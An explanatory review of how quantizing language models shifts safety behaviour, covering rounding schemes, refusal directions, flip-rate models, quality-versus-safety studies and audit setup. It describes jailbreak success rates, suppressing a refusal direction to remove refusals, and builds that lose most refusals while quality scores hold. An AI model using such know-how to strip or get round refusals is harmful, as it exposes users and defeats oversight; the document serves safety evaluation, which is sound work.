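# Evaluating the safety alignment of quantized language models

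## What quantization changes in a model, and what a safety test compares

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, several billion numbers that developers normally store in 16 bits each, in BF16 or FP16 format. Quantization stores these numbers in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4, to save memory and time. The saving can determine whether someone can run a model at all. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 175 billion weights of GPT-3 take up 326 GB at 16 bits, while the graphics processor used in its experiments had 80 GB of memory.

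Many people who download an open-weight model run a compressed copy. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, observes that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, about a quarter the size of the original, and that a third party often makes them with a single command. Debian's copy of the README for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal machines, gives a one-line command for converting a 16-bit file to a 4-bit one. The developer usually ran its safety tests on the original, so anyone who relies on those tests needs to know whether their build (a weight file in a particular format, run with particular settings) still behaves like the model the developer tested. The 16-bit original is the full-precision baseline for that comparison.

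### How rounding works

A quantizer splits the weights into small groups, chooses a step size for each group, and stores every weight as a whole number of steps. Four bits allow sixteen codes, and a simple scheme uses the fifteen from −7 to 7. For example, in a group with weights 0.02, −0.06, 0.11 and 0.70, the largest weight is stored as 7, so the step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. The other three weights use the same step, although it is large relative to their values.

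| Original weight | Code at 4 bits | Value after 4-bit rounding | Value after 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| −0.06 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.061 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.110 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.700 |

The large weight is unchanged, the smallest becomes zero, and −0.06 grows in magnitude by two thirds. Any weight in this group between −0.05 and 0.05 would become zero, so the small weights lose most of their information. At 8 bits, the codes run from −127 to 127 and the step shrinks to about 0.0055. The errors nearly disappear, so an 8-bit build can serve as a control that has lost almost nothing.

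The formula varies between implementations. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) defines the operation as Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), where the step Δ is the largest absolute weight divided by 2^(N−1) for N bits. At 4 bits the divisor is 8, compared with 7 in the example above. Some schemes also store an offset so that the codes can cover a range not centred on zero; NVIDIA calls these affine, as opposed to symmetric. Group size matters more than these differences. Hugging Face's *Quantization concepts* contrasts using one scale for a whole tensor (a full table of weights) with using a separate scale for each channel or group. With smaller groups, a single large weight reduces the precision of fewer other weights, but the extra scales take up space. Kaya's default 4-bit builds use groups of 64 and take 4.50 bits per weight including scales and offsets, compared with 5.00 for groups of 32.

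### Weights, activations and the cache

Quantization can also round activations, the intermediate values that a model computes as it processes a prompt. In the usual shorthand, W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for each. Whether activations are rounded affects what a test can assume. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) points out that in a weight-only build, the error in the weights is fixed once the build exists, so it is the same for every prompt. How that error propagates through the network still varies by prompt. Rounding activations adds an error that itself depends on the input.

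The KV cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, which the model reads at every step instead of recomputing them. It grows with the context and can take up most of the memory. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) studied models whose weights stayed at 16 bits while only the cache was rounded. The rounding added some error to every attention score, which determines how much each earlier token counts. A few channels with unusually wide ranges make the cache harder to round accurately. Cache precision is a serving setting, separate from the weight file, so two operators can load the same file and run different builds. For example, the formats that NVIDIA lists for its Model Optimizer software include FP8 and 4-bit options for the cache alone.

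### Calibration data and the common formats

Plain round-to-nearest handles each weight independently, as in the example above. GPTQ and AWQ instead use calibration data, a small set of sample texts run through the original model to record the inputs each layer receives. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence. After each rounding, it adjusts the remaining weights to minimize the squared error between the layer's new and original outputs on the calibration inputs. AWQ identifies the channels with the largest activations and scales up their weights before rounding, which reduces the relative error where it would do the most damage. Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can overfit its calibration texts, whereas AWQ uses only average activation magnitudes from them.

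Calibration texts are often unlike conversation. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) calibrated four compression methods on 128 passages of 512 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The objectives of GPTQ and AWQ do not refer to refusal, and encyclopaedia text contains few examples of it.

Developers of these methods have mostly judged them by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a reference text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. For the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, Lin and colleagues report a perplexity of 10.86 at 16 bits, 23.54 after plain rounding to 3 bits, and 11.39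 with AWQ at 3 bits. AWQ therefore avoided most of the loss from plain rounding, but these figures measure only predictive quality.

The formats that recur in safety comparisons are these. The bits per weight are those of Kaya's builds where a decimal is given.

| Format | What it is | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | Integer weights, usually 4 or 8 bits, with compensation for earlier rounding | 4.50 (4-bit) |
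| AWQ | 4-bit integer weights, with important channels rescaled first | 4.50 |
| GGUF Q8_0 | 8-bit weights in llama.cpp's file format | 8.51 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | A llama.cpp mixture, mostly 4-bit with some tensors at higher precision | 5.00 |
| bitsandbytes NF4 | Sixteen unevenly spaced values, packed more densely near zero | 4, plus scales |
| FP8 | 8-bit floating-point numbers, often for activations as well as weights | 8, plus scales |
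| MXFP4 | 4-bit floating-point numbers, with one shared scale per block of 32 | 4.25 |

A format's name does not fully specify a build. According to Qwen's *llama.cpp* page, the program quantizes only the weights, restores them to higher precision for computation, and can mix several types within one file. Debian's manual page for *llama-quantize* lists an optional importance matrix, which is how llama.cpp uses calibration data. Two files labelled Q4_K_M may therefore contain different numbers. The manual page also warns that quantizing an already quantized file can severely reduce quality. A procedure that works on one model can also fail on another. Kaya's GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B was sound, but the same procedure broke Qwen2.5-3B so badly that Kaya excluded it.

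*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough guide to the performance lost with each format. Across five models, the average loss was below 1% for two 8-bit methods. The 4-bit averages ranged from 1.8% for AWQ to 6.9% for NF4, with wide variation by model and task.

### Refusal starts with the first few words

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. A refusal may be several hundred tokens long, but its opening largely determines the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers then tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, which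 has had no safety training. It gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when they started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". They also compared the next-token probabilities of trained and untrained versions at each position and found that the difference was concentrated in the first few tokens, which suggests that safety training worked largely by changing how replies begin.

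Refusal seems to depend on a small part of a model's internal activity. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction, a fixed pattern across the thousands of activation values, that controlled refusal. Suppressing it largely eliminated refusals of harmful requests, and strengthening it made the models refuse harmless ones.

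Later work has qualified this finding without refuting it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction affects refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues extracted directions for eleven sets of prompts, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (identical directions would score 1). Yet pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together.

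So a rounding error that pushes activations along one of these few directions could shift refusal on many prompts at once but barely change perplexity, because perplexity reflects everything the model represents. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction when they call refusal "a behavior, not a likelihood".

The evidence from real builds only partly fits this account. When models wrote their own opening words, Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around refusal) 10.3 percentage points less often than its baseline. When Kaya fixed the opening words, the difference shrank to 1.3 points, within the noise. This would be expected if the rounding had mainly changed how replies begin. But 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B showed a shift only when the opening was supplied. Kaya also measured how far each build of Qwen2.5-3B moved along the refusal direction. Several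 moved nearly as far as the default 4-bit build without becoming more compliant, so a safety test still needs to check the replies as well as the activations.

### Why some decisions flip and others do not

At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Under greedy decoding, which most of these studies use, the model picks the token with the highest logit. The gap between the top two logits is the decision's margin. For example, the first token of a refusal might lead the first token of a compliant reply by 0.3 on one harmful prompt and by 3 on another. If those tokens were the only two options, the refusal token would have a probability of about 57% on the first prompt and 95% on the second. Greedy decoding gives a refusal both times, so a table of results would record the two prompts identically.

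If rounding reduces each gap by 0.5, the narrow one falls from 0.3 to −0.2. The compliant token now scores higher, and the rest of the reply follows from it. The wide gap falls from 3.0 to 2.5, so the reply still opens with a refusal. If rounding had instead widened the gaps by the same amount, the narrow one would have grown to 0.8, making the refusal firmer.

Felicio tested this account on 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. A token choice flips only if the shift towards the boundary exceeds the margin, and among narrow decisions the shifts went down about as often as up (the median share of downward shifts was 50.4%). This gives a simple approximation for small errors:

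flip rate ≈ ½ × (density of margins near zero) × (average size of the shift)

The factor of one half is there because only shifts towards the boundary can flip a decision. The density term depends on both the model and the prompts, so the same build can show many flips on one test set and few on another. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small models that make a decision in a single pass, 4% of items had a margin below one on material like the training data, compared with 59% on public test sets. This gap accounted for much of the difference in how many decisions the same compression changed.

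*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) estimates the probability that quantization flips a decision in reward models, which score replies to choose the better of two. It treats the quantization error as normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, so a decision with margin m flips with probability Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ were 0.5 in the invented example, the narrow refusal would flip with a probability of 27%, and the wide one about once in a billion. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, between 88.9% and 100% of the observed flips had a margin below 2σ.

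Language models answering questions show a similar pattern. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 50 quantized models with their originals. Answers the original model was uncertain about changed 10 to 20% of the time, while confident answers changed less than 2% of the time on most datasets. More answers changed when the researchers made models less certain before quantizing them, which suggests that uncertainty helps cause the changes. The study tested social bias, though, and margins may be distributed differently for refusal.

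The noise model worked badly in *The Vulnerability Window* for some models used as judges. For one 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, including many with margins of three to five times σ. Wu and colleagues, whose proposal is described in *Sirius-Tiamat*, dispute whether the error behaves like noise at all. They argue that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion, with a constant offset, and that a straight line fitted to the margins predicts flip rates in 16 language models. The disagreement matters for safety because errors that push equally in both directions mostly cancel in the refusal rate, at least where as many prompts lie just on one side of the boundary as on the other, whereas a constant offset would push all prompts in the same direction.

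Kaya has the most direct evidence on refusal. Shuffled or random errors of the same size as the real rounding error moved refusal both up and down in two models, with an average shift close to zero, whereas the real error moved it in a definite direction in each model. Reversing the sign of the error reversed the sign of the estimated shift. The direction of a change in refusal therefore seems to depend on the particular build, and a result for one 4-bit file is weak evidence about another. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that different 3- and 4-bit methods make their largest errors on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82 across 50 pairs of methods. The two findings are compatible, because methods can make large errors on the same inputs and still shift the replies in different directions.

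### What the comparison covers

A safety test compares refusal, tool use and instruction following. Refusal includes over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. In tool use, the model writes a structured request to an outside function, such as a search engine or a database, reads the result, and continues. A quantized build might refuse exactly as before and still choose the wrong function or garble an argument. Testing refusal only in conversation would also leave a gap, because *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusal through tool calls fails under weaker interference than refusal in chat. Instruction following means meeting the explicit requirements of the prompt, such as length, format or words to avoid.

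Short, simple prompts may not reveal a difference in any of these. Prompt complexity is the number of rules or constraints that a prompt asks the model to satisfy; Mekala and colleagues asked for stories under 9, 23 and 39 constraints. Suppose rounding gave each rule an independent 1% chance of failing. A reply under 9 rules would then break at least one of them about 9% of the time, and a reply under 39 rules about 32% of the time. Context load is the amount, kind and placement of the other text around the request. Mekala and colleagues also hid facts in passages of 8,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The baseline model also has difficulty with complex prompts and long contexts, so a poor score on them does not by itself show that quantization is responsible. The quantity of interest is the interaction, which is how much the effect of quantization differs between light and heavy conditions.

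These measures compare two builds and don't show how safe either one is. Suppose a baseline refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts. A quantized build also refuses 80, but it complies with six prompts the baseline refused and refuses six the baseline complied with. The paired shift, the difference in refusal rate on identical prompts, is zero. The churn, the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction, is 12%. The conditional flip rate, the share of the baseline's refusals that turned into compliance, is 6 out of 80, or 7.5%. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Akcora and Leung, 2026) makes a related distinction for ordinary questions by measuring how much two builds' correct answers overlap, independently of how many each gets right.

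A paired shift can also look like an improvement without being one. In Kaya's tests, Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. But the 4-bit build's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style was also 5.7 points higher than at full precision, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The 8-bit build stayed close to the baseline, so it too answered more than four in ten of the jailbreak prompts. Some of those prompts were mild, and whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the model is for, not on how close it is to the baseline.

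## Why good quality scores do not show that safety survived

Quality tests take little compute and are easy to automate, so people who quantize a model often run them first. If the scores match the original's, they may skip the safety tests or save them for builds that look damaged. This shortcut works only if a build that loses refusals also loses quality. In one clear exception, Xu and colleagues' Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals when they rounded its KV cache, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests the shortcut directly for the more common case of rounded weights. It cites two studies from 2024, *Decoding Compressed Trust* and *Beyond Perplexity*, as early evidence that compression can change safety-related behaviour in a model that remains useful.

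### A test on 51 builds

Kadadekar, an independent researcher, used six models from four families: Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion), Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. Each model came in several GGUF precisions, from 16 or 8 bits down to the very coarse Q2_K. Another 11 builds used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. Six of the 51 builds served as baselines.

Every build answered 735 quality prompts on ordinary tasks such as summarizing, answering questions and writing code. Kadadekar scored the replies mainly with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the two share in order. A third score measured coherence. Each build also answered 468 safety prompts: 100 plainly harmful requests (AdvBench), 120 jailbreak prompts, 50 questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA)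 and 198 that test for social stereotypes (BBQ).

Kadadekar called a build a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate fell by 10 or more. If quality fell by between 2 and 5 points instead, the build was a near case. Nine builds were hidden dangers and one was a near case.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) | Same runtime as its baseline |
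|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | No |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | No |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | No |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | No |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | Yes |
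| Mistral-7B | Q2_K (near case) | −2.1 | −11.4 | Yes |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are in the table. The other four are all from the Qwen2.5 models, and their refusal rates also fell by 14 to 48 points. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, BERTScore also fell by about 13 points, so a quality check would have detected the damage. In contrast, none of the GGUF builds at Q4_K_M and above was a hidden danger, and their refusal rates, based on a judge model's labels, changed by less than 3 points.

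In the first row, the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B refused 25.5% of the harmful prompts, compared with 93.6% for the baseline. An evaluation that relied on quality scores would have recorded this build as an improvement.

### How pooling models hides the problem

A positive correlation between quality and refusal across many models is weak support for using quality scores to judge safety, because the relationship can reverse within a single model. In an invented example, two quantized builds of model A lose 5 and 10 points of quality, and 20 and 40 points of refusal. Two builds of model B gain 1 and 2 points of quality, but lose 10 and 20 points of refusal. If each baseline is included as a point at zero, the correlation is +1 within model A and −1 within model B.

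Pooling all six points gives a correlation of +0.77, which misleadingly suggests that quality tracks safety. A straight line through the pooled points would predict that the second build of model B lost about 5 points of refusal, but it lost 20. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses the trend within them.

Something similar happened in the real data. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), an earlier account of the same builds from the same project, gives the correlation between BERTScore and refusal for each model. The values range from −0.69 for Phi-2 to +0.94 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the pooled value is +0.12. The pooled value rises to +0.49 without Llama-3.2-1B and becomes negative without the Q2_K builds. These calculations predate the AWQ and GPTQ builds of the two 7B models.

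Kadadekar repeated the comparison for 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. In all 36, the correlation was positive for at least one model and negative for at least one other. Mixed signs would be common even if quality and safety were unrelated, because each model's correlation would then be positive or negative by chance, and with six models a pairing would show both signs 31 times out of 32. The count therefore gives no reason to trust quality as a guide to safety, but it also doesn't show that the two reliably move in opposite directions in some models. Kadadekar acknowledges that each correlation rests on few builds, and puts more weight on the individual hidden dangers.

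### How much of the loss came from quantization

Every AWQ and GPTQ result in the table, including the largest losses, reflects a change of runtime as well as a change of format. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, and the AWQ and GPTQ builds through separate Python libraries. Each model had only one baseline, a GGUF build run in Ollama. For the two 7B models, that baseline was an 8-bit build.

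Some of the quality scores suggest that the runtime affected the results. ROUGE-L rose by 26 points for the AWQ build of Llama-3.2-1B and by 27 for the GPTQ build, and rounding the weights seems unlikely to improve a model that much. Banterhearts attributes the gains to the builds writing long, fluent answers to harmful requests instead of short refusals. But the quality prompts Kadadekar describes are ordinary tasks, where refusals should be rare. A difference in how the two runtimes format a conversation or end a reply would be a simpler explanation. Banterhearts states that all formats of a model received the same prompt templates, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Running the 16-bit models in the second runtime would have separated the effect of the runtime from that of quantization.

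The three GGUF builds in the table avoid this problem, but their losses depend on the method of scoring. The refusal rates in the table come from matching about 15 stock phrases. By the labels of the judge model, which reads the reply, the three builds lost only 3.6, 3.7 and 8.4 points, all below the 10-point threshold. The Mistral-7B results are doubtful for a related reason: phrase matching found refusals in 23.6% of the baseline's replies, and the judge found them in 91.3%. A change in wording could explain much of the apparent loss. (Kadadekar reports, however, that relabelling by a second judge model left all ten classifications unchanged.)

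The remaining five builds, AWQ and GPTQ versions of the smaller models, lost between 22 and 44 points even by the judge's labels, so their behaviour did change, though the cause is uncertain.

These builds, as Kadadekar ran them, scored well on quality and refused far less than their baselines. The cause hardly matters for judging whether quality scores can replace safety tests, but it matters a great deal for choosing a format. Banterhearts advises against ever using AWQ or GPTQ in safety-critical applications, and the study's design can't support advice that strong. The study also covers only models up to 7B and single-turn English prompts, and it used the quantizers' default settings. It has one author, and an independent replication with matched runtimes would be more useful than further analysis of the same 51 builds.

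### Evidence from other benchmarks

*UNICOMP*, a benchmark by von Rad, Cao and Geiger for the language-processing conference EMNLP 2026, provides better evidence on the general point. It compares seven compression methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Three are quantizers: AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits, and SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. The other four either prune the model by removing weights or distill it by training a smaller model to imitate it. Each score is the percentage of the original model's result that the compressed model retained. The safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and avoidance of over-refusal.

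Across 17 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04, while robustness to noisy input had a correlation of +0.86 with performance. The −0.04 figure pools two models, but the correlation is also weak within each. Calculated separately from the published scores, it is +0.20 for Llama (nine points) and +0.24 for Qwen (eight points). With so few points, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

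The individual scores are more telling:

| Build | Knowledge retained | Safety retained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | 99.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | 99.0% | 93.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | 99.1% | 86.8% |

AWQ and GPTQ score almost the same on knowledge tests, but their Llama builds differ by almost 14 points on safety. A poor quality score does not prove that safety was lost, either. Von Rad and colleagues pruned half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with a method called Wanda, and the model kept only 40% of its reasoning score but all of its safety score.

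These safety scores also have weaknesses. The classifier that labelled replies as harmful agreed with human labels on only 61.5% of the jailbreak items that the researchers checked. The safety score also includes over-refusal, so a lower value could mean that a build complies with more harmful requests, refuses more harmless ones, or both.

Kaya tested a measure closer to perplexity, the probability each build gave to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. The loss on this measure did not predict the change in refusal across formats. MXFP4 lost the most in all three models, yet the MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B was no more likely than the original to continue a harmful reply that had been started for it. The default 4-bit build, which lost less, was more likely to do so.

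Kaya also made an experimental copy of Llama-3.2-3B with half the usual rounding error. Its loss was 0.005 nats per token higher than the original's, which raises perplexity by about 0.5%. A routine check would probably miss a rise that small, yet the copy's compliance rate on jailbreak prompts was 5.8 percentage points lower than the original's. In this case the copy was more cautious, but a perplexity check would have been just as likely to miss a change that made it less cautious.

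### Why the audits disagree

Even studies that test safety directly reach different conclusions about quantization. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that every quantization technique it covered weakened safety. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found little general harm. They collected about 322,000 replies from nine models, each tested at 16 bits, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ. At 4 bits, the share of attacks that succeeded stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models.

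*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) falls between these positions. The study applied four quantization methods to Llama and Mistral models, and the safest method at 4 bits varied from case to case. At 2 bits, the safest methods were those that round groups of weights jointly instead of one at a time. By Kaya's count, the study covered 66 quantized variants, so the variation at 4 bits is unlikely to result from testing too few.

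Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. In Prasad and Pal's study, the clearest damage was in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety before quantization. The share of attacks that succeeded against it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. This fits the earlier account of narrow margins. But a strong baseline didn't protect Llama-3.2-1B in Kadadekar's tests, and Phi-2, which refused only 58.6% of the prompts at 16 bits, lost at most 4.5 percentage points in any GGUF format.

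Changes in refusal depend on the particular build as well as the model, so audits of the same model can disagree. Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds refused 23 and 21 points less often than the baseline. Kaya's AWQ build showed no clear change, and the GPTQ build complied with jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often. They used different implementations of the same methods, with groups of 128 weights in one case and 64 in the other. Kaya also compared each build with a 16-bit original in the same runtime.

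If a model refuses practically every prompt in a test, the test will not show a moderate loss of margin. The judge labeled all of Llama-3.2-3B's responses to Kadadekar's harmful prompts as refusals at every GGUF precision that Banterhearts lists, including Q2_K. Refusal may have been undamaged, or the prompts may have been too blatant to reveal the damage. Kharinaev and colleagues built a new set of open-ended prompts, OpenSafetyMini, because they considered the existing benchmarks too simple to separate models. Quantization also affects some kinds of decisions more than others, according to Kaya's summary of the sixteen-model study by Wu and colleagues.

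**Number of attempts.** *Q-resafe* generated 49 replies per request for some of its tests, each with different sampling settings, whereas Kadadekar and Kaya mostly took one greedy reply. This difference alone can make accurate tests of the same model give very different results. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, and quantization raises this to 2%. With one reply per prompt, the difference is one percentage point, which is easily lost in noise. If an attack counts as successful when any of 49 independent replies complies, the success rate rises from 39% to 63%. *Q-resafe* also includes methods that fine-tune the model during quantization, and the fine-tuning can weaken refusal by itself.

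Sampling temperature, which controls how random each token choice is, is another difference. Prasad and Pal varied it from 0 to 1.0 and concluded that it posed a larger risk than quantization. In vulnerable models, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at the highest temperature, even where the average attack success rate had changed little. Quantization and temperature generally did not worsen each other's effects, so the results give no reason to expect that a high temperature will expose hidden quantization damage.

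Many audits compare the original model with only one quantized version. Rath and Maliakkal (2026) object in *Quantization Undoes Alignment* that this cannot distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden failure below some precision. In Kadadekar's tests, Llama-3.2-1B refused 90.5% of the prompts at Q4_K_M, 80.0% at Q3_K_S and 36.8% at Q2_K, as measured by phrase matching. Auditors would have judged GGUF quantization safe for this model if they had tested only Q4_K_M, and disastrous if they had tested only Q2_K.

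The audits therefore contradict each other less than they first appear to. They suggest that ordinary 4-bit quantization often has little effect on refusal but sometimes has a large one, and they do not yet provide a reliable way to tell which is true of a new build. To resolve the remaining conflicts, researchers would need to run the same weight files on the same prompts in the same runtime.

### Internal measurements did not find the dangerous builds

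Measurements of a build's internal activity might show that it is dangerous even if quality scores cannot. Kadadekar tried four such measurements on 17 builds: the six 16-bit models and the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds.

The first probe measured how much quantization changed the model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply, because the opening words of a refusal are important. The change was no different in the hidden dangers than in other builds (p = 0.61). The second probe compared the refusal direction before and after quantization. The two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every quantized build, including those that had lost most of their refusals. A model can evidently keep the direction almost intact and still fail to activate it strongly enough on a harmful prompt. The third probe looked for changes in calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its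 accuracy, and also did not distinguish the dangerous builds from the others.

For the fourth probe, Kadadekar selected the 5% of neurons in each tested layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization did disturb these neurons more than the others, by a factor of 1.39, a difference far too large to be chance. But it disturbed them about equally in dangerous and harmless builds (p = 0.98), so the measurement could not be used to identify the dangerous ones.

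With only 17 builds, the probes could have missed a moderate effect. They may also have failed because they compared 16-bit and quantized weights within the Hugging Face software, whereas the loss of refusals was measured by comparing that software with Ollama. If the change of runtime caused part of the loss, probes that examine only the weights would have missed that part.

Kaya's measurements along the refusal direction do not have this problem, but they did not reliably predict changes in behaviour either. Kadadekar had more success with a screen based on the wording of refusals, but that also requires the build to respond to harmful prompts. The recommendation is to run quality and safety tests in parallel, so that a good quality score never leads to the safety tests being cancelled.

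## Choosing the baseline, the control builds and the serving settings

In Kadadekar's results, the largest drops in refusal came from builds that differed from their baselines in both format and runtime (the program that loads the weights and generates text). To separate the two effects, a tester quantizes one set of 16-bit weights, then runs the original and quantized builds in the same runtime with the same settings and prompts. Finding the settings is much of the work, because many are defaults that the tester never chose.

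Even when the baseline and the quantized build are well matched, some labels will differ for trivial reasons. Two controls that take little effort help show how many such differences to expect. Running the baseline twice shows whether the setup gives the same replies each time. Testing an 8-bit build made with the same tool shows how many labels change when the weights are almost identical to the original's.

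### What to fix and record

| Setting | What to record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source checkpoint | Exact release, and a hash (digital fingerprint) of the weight files | Two files with the same name can hold different weights |
| Conversion tool | Name, version, format, group size, layers kept at higher precision | Two tools can implement the same method differently |
| Calibration data | Source, number and length of the texts | GPTQ and AWQ choose their rounding from these texts |
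| Chat template | The template itself, with any date field set to a constant | Some templates insert today's date, so the prompt changes overnight |
| System prompt | Full text, including any default | Some templates add one silently |
| Decoding | Temperature, other sampling settings, repetition penalty, seed | Runtimes have different defaults |
| Reply cap | Maximum number of new tokens | A reply cut short can hide compliance |
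| Runtime | Name, version, launch options, tool-call parser | The same weights can give different scores |
| KV cache | Precision, and whether the runtime reuses cached prompts | The launch command can change both without touching the weight file |
| Batch setting | Number of requests processed together | Results can depend on batch size |
| Hardware | Model and number of processors | Different processors can round differently |

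Kaya is a good example of this record-keeping. It identifies each 16-bit checkpoint by a hash of its weight files and names the version of the conversion tool. For the AWQ and GPTQ builds, it also describes the calibration set, which is 128 sequences of 512 tokens from the tool's default text. Llama-3.2-3B's template inserts the current date, so Kaya set it to a fixed date. Qwen2.5-3B's template adds a default system prompt, which is harmless as long as every build receives it.

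The safest way to match prompts is to format each conversation once and send every runtime the resulting token IDs instead of text. Kaya did this for llama.cpp, then checked that the server had processed the same number of tokens as it was sent, which would not have been the case if it had added a token.

A tester can mistakenly use a quantized model as the baseline. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, downloaded nine small models through Ollama under their ordinary names and received 4-bit Q4_K_M copies. A tester who wants the original has to request the 16-bit version explicitly. Someone who publishes a quantized build can also deliberately make it misbehave, so a tester should record who made each file and, where possible, convert the official weights directly.

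### A 16-bit baseline for every runtime

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much the runtime matters when the weights stay the same. They ran 16-bit models in five runtimes and in Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. They kept the prompts, decoding and hardware the same, and each runtime handled one request at a time. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the success rate of attacks from JailbreakBench, a set of adversarial prompts, varied by 8.9 percentage points between runtimes, while Llama 3.1 8B consistently resisted the attacks.

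Pape and colleagues looked for causes using mathematics and science questions rather than the jailbreak prompts, so the source of the 8.9-point swing remains uncertain. However, the problems they found could affect any prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the DeepSeek model scored 78.5% in transformers and 61.9% in Ollama. Ollama added a start-of-text token to every prompt, even with the option that should pass prompts through unchanged, and removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens that have already appeared. In a separate test, switching off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points.

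These defaults could plausibly have skewed the comparisons in Kadadekar's 51-build study. If that version of Ollama applied the same penalty, it affected the baselines but not the AWQ and GPTQ builds. Running a 16-bit baseline in each runtime applies such a default to both the baseline and the quantized build. The effect may not cancel perfectly, because a quantized build could react to the penalty a little differently, but the comparison then shows the effect of quantization under the settings people use.

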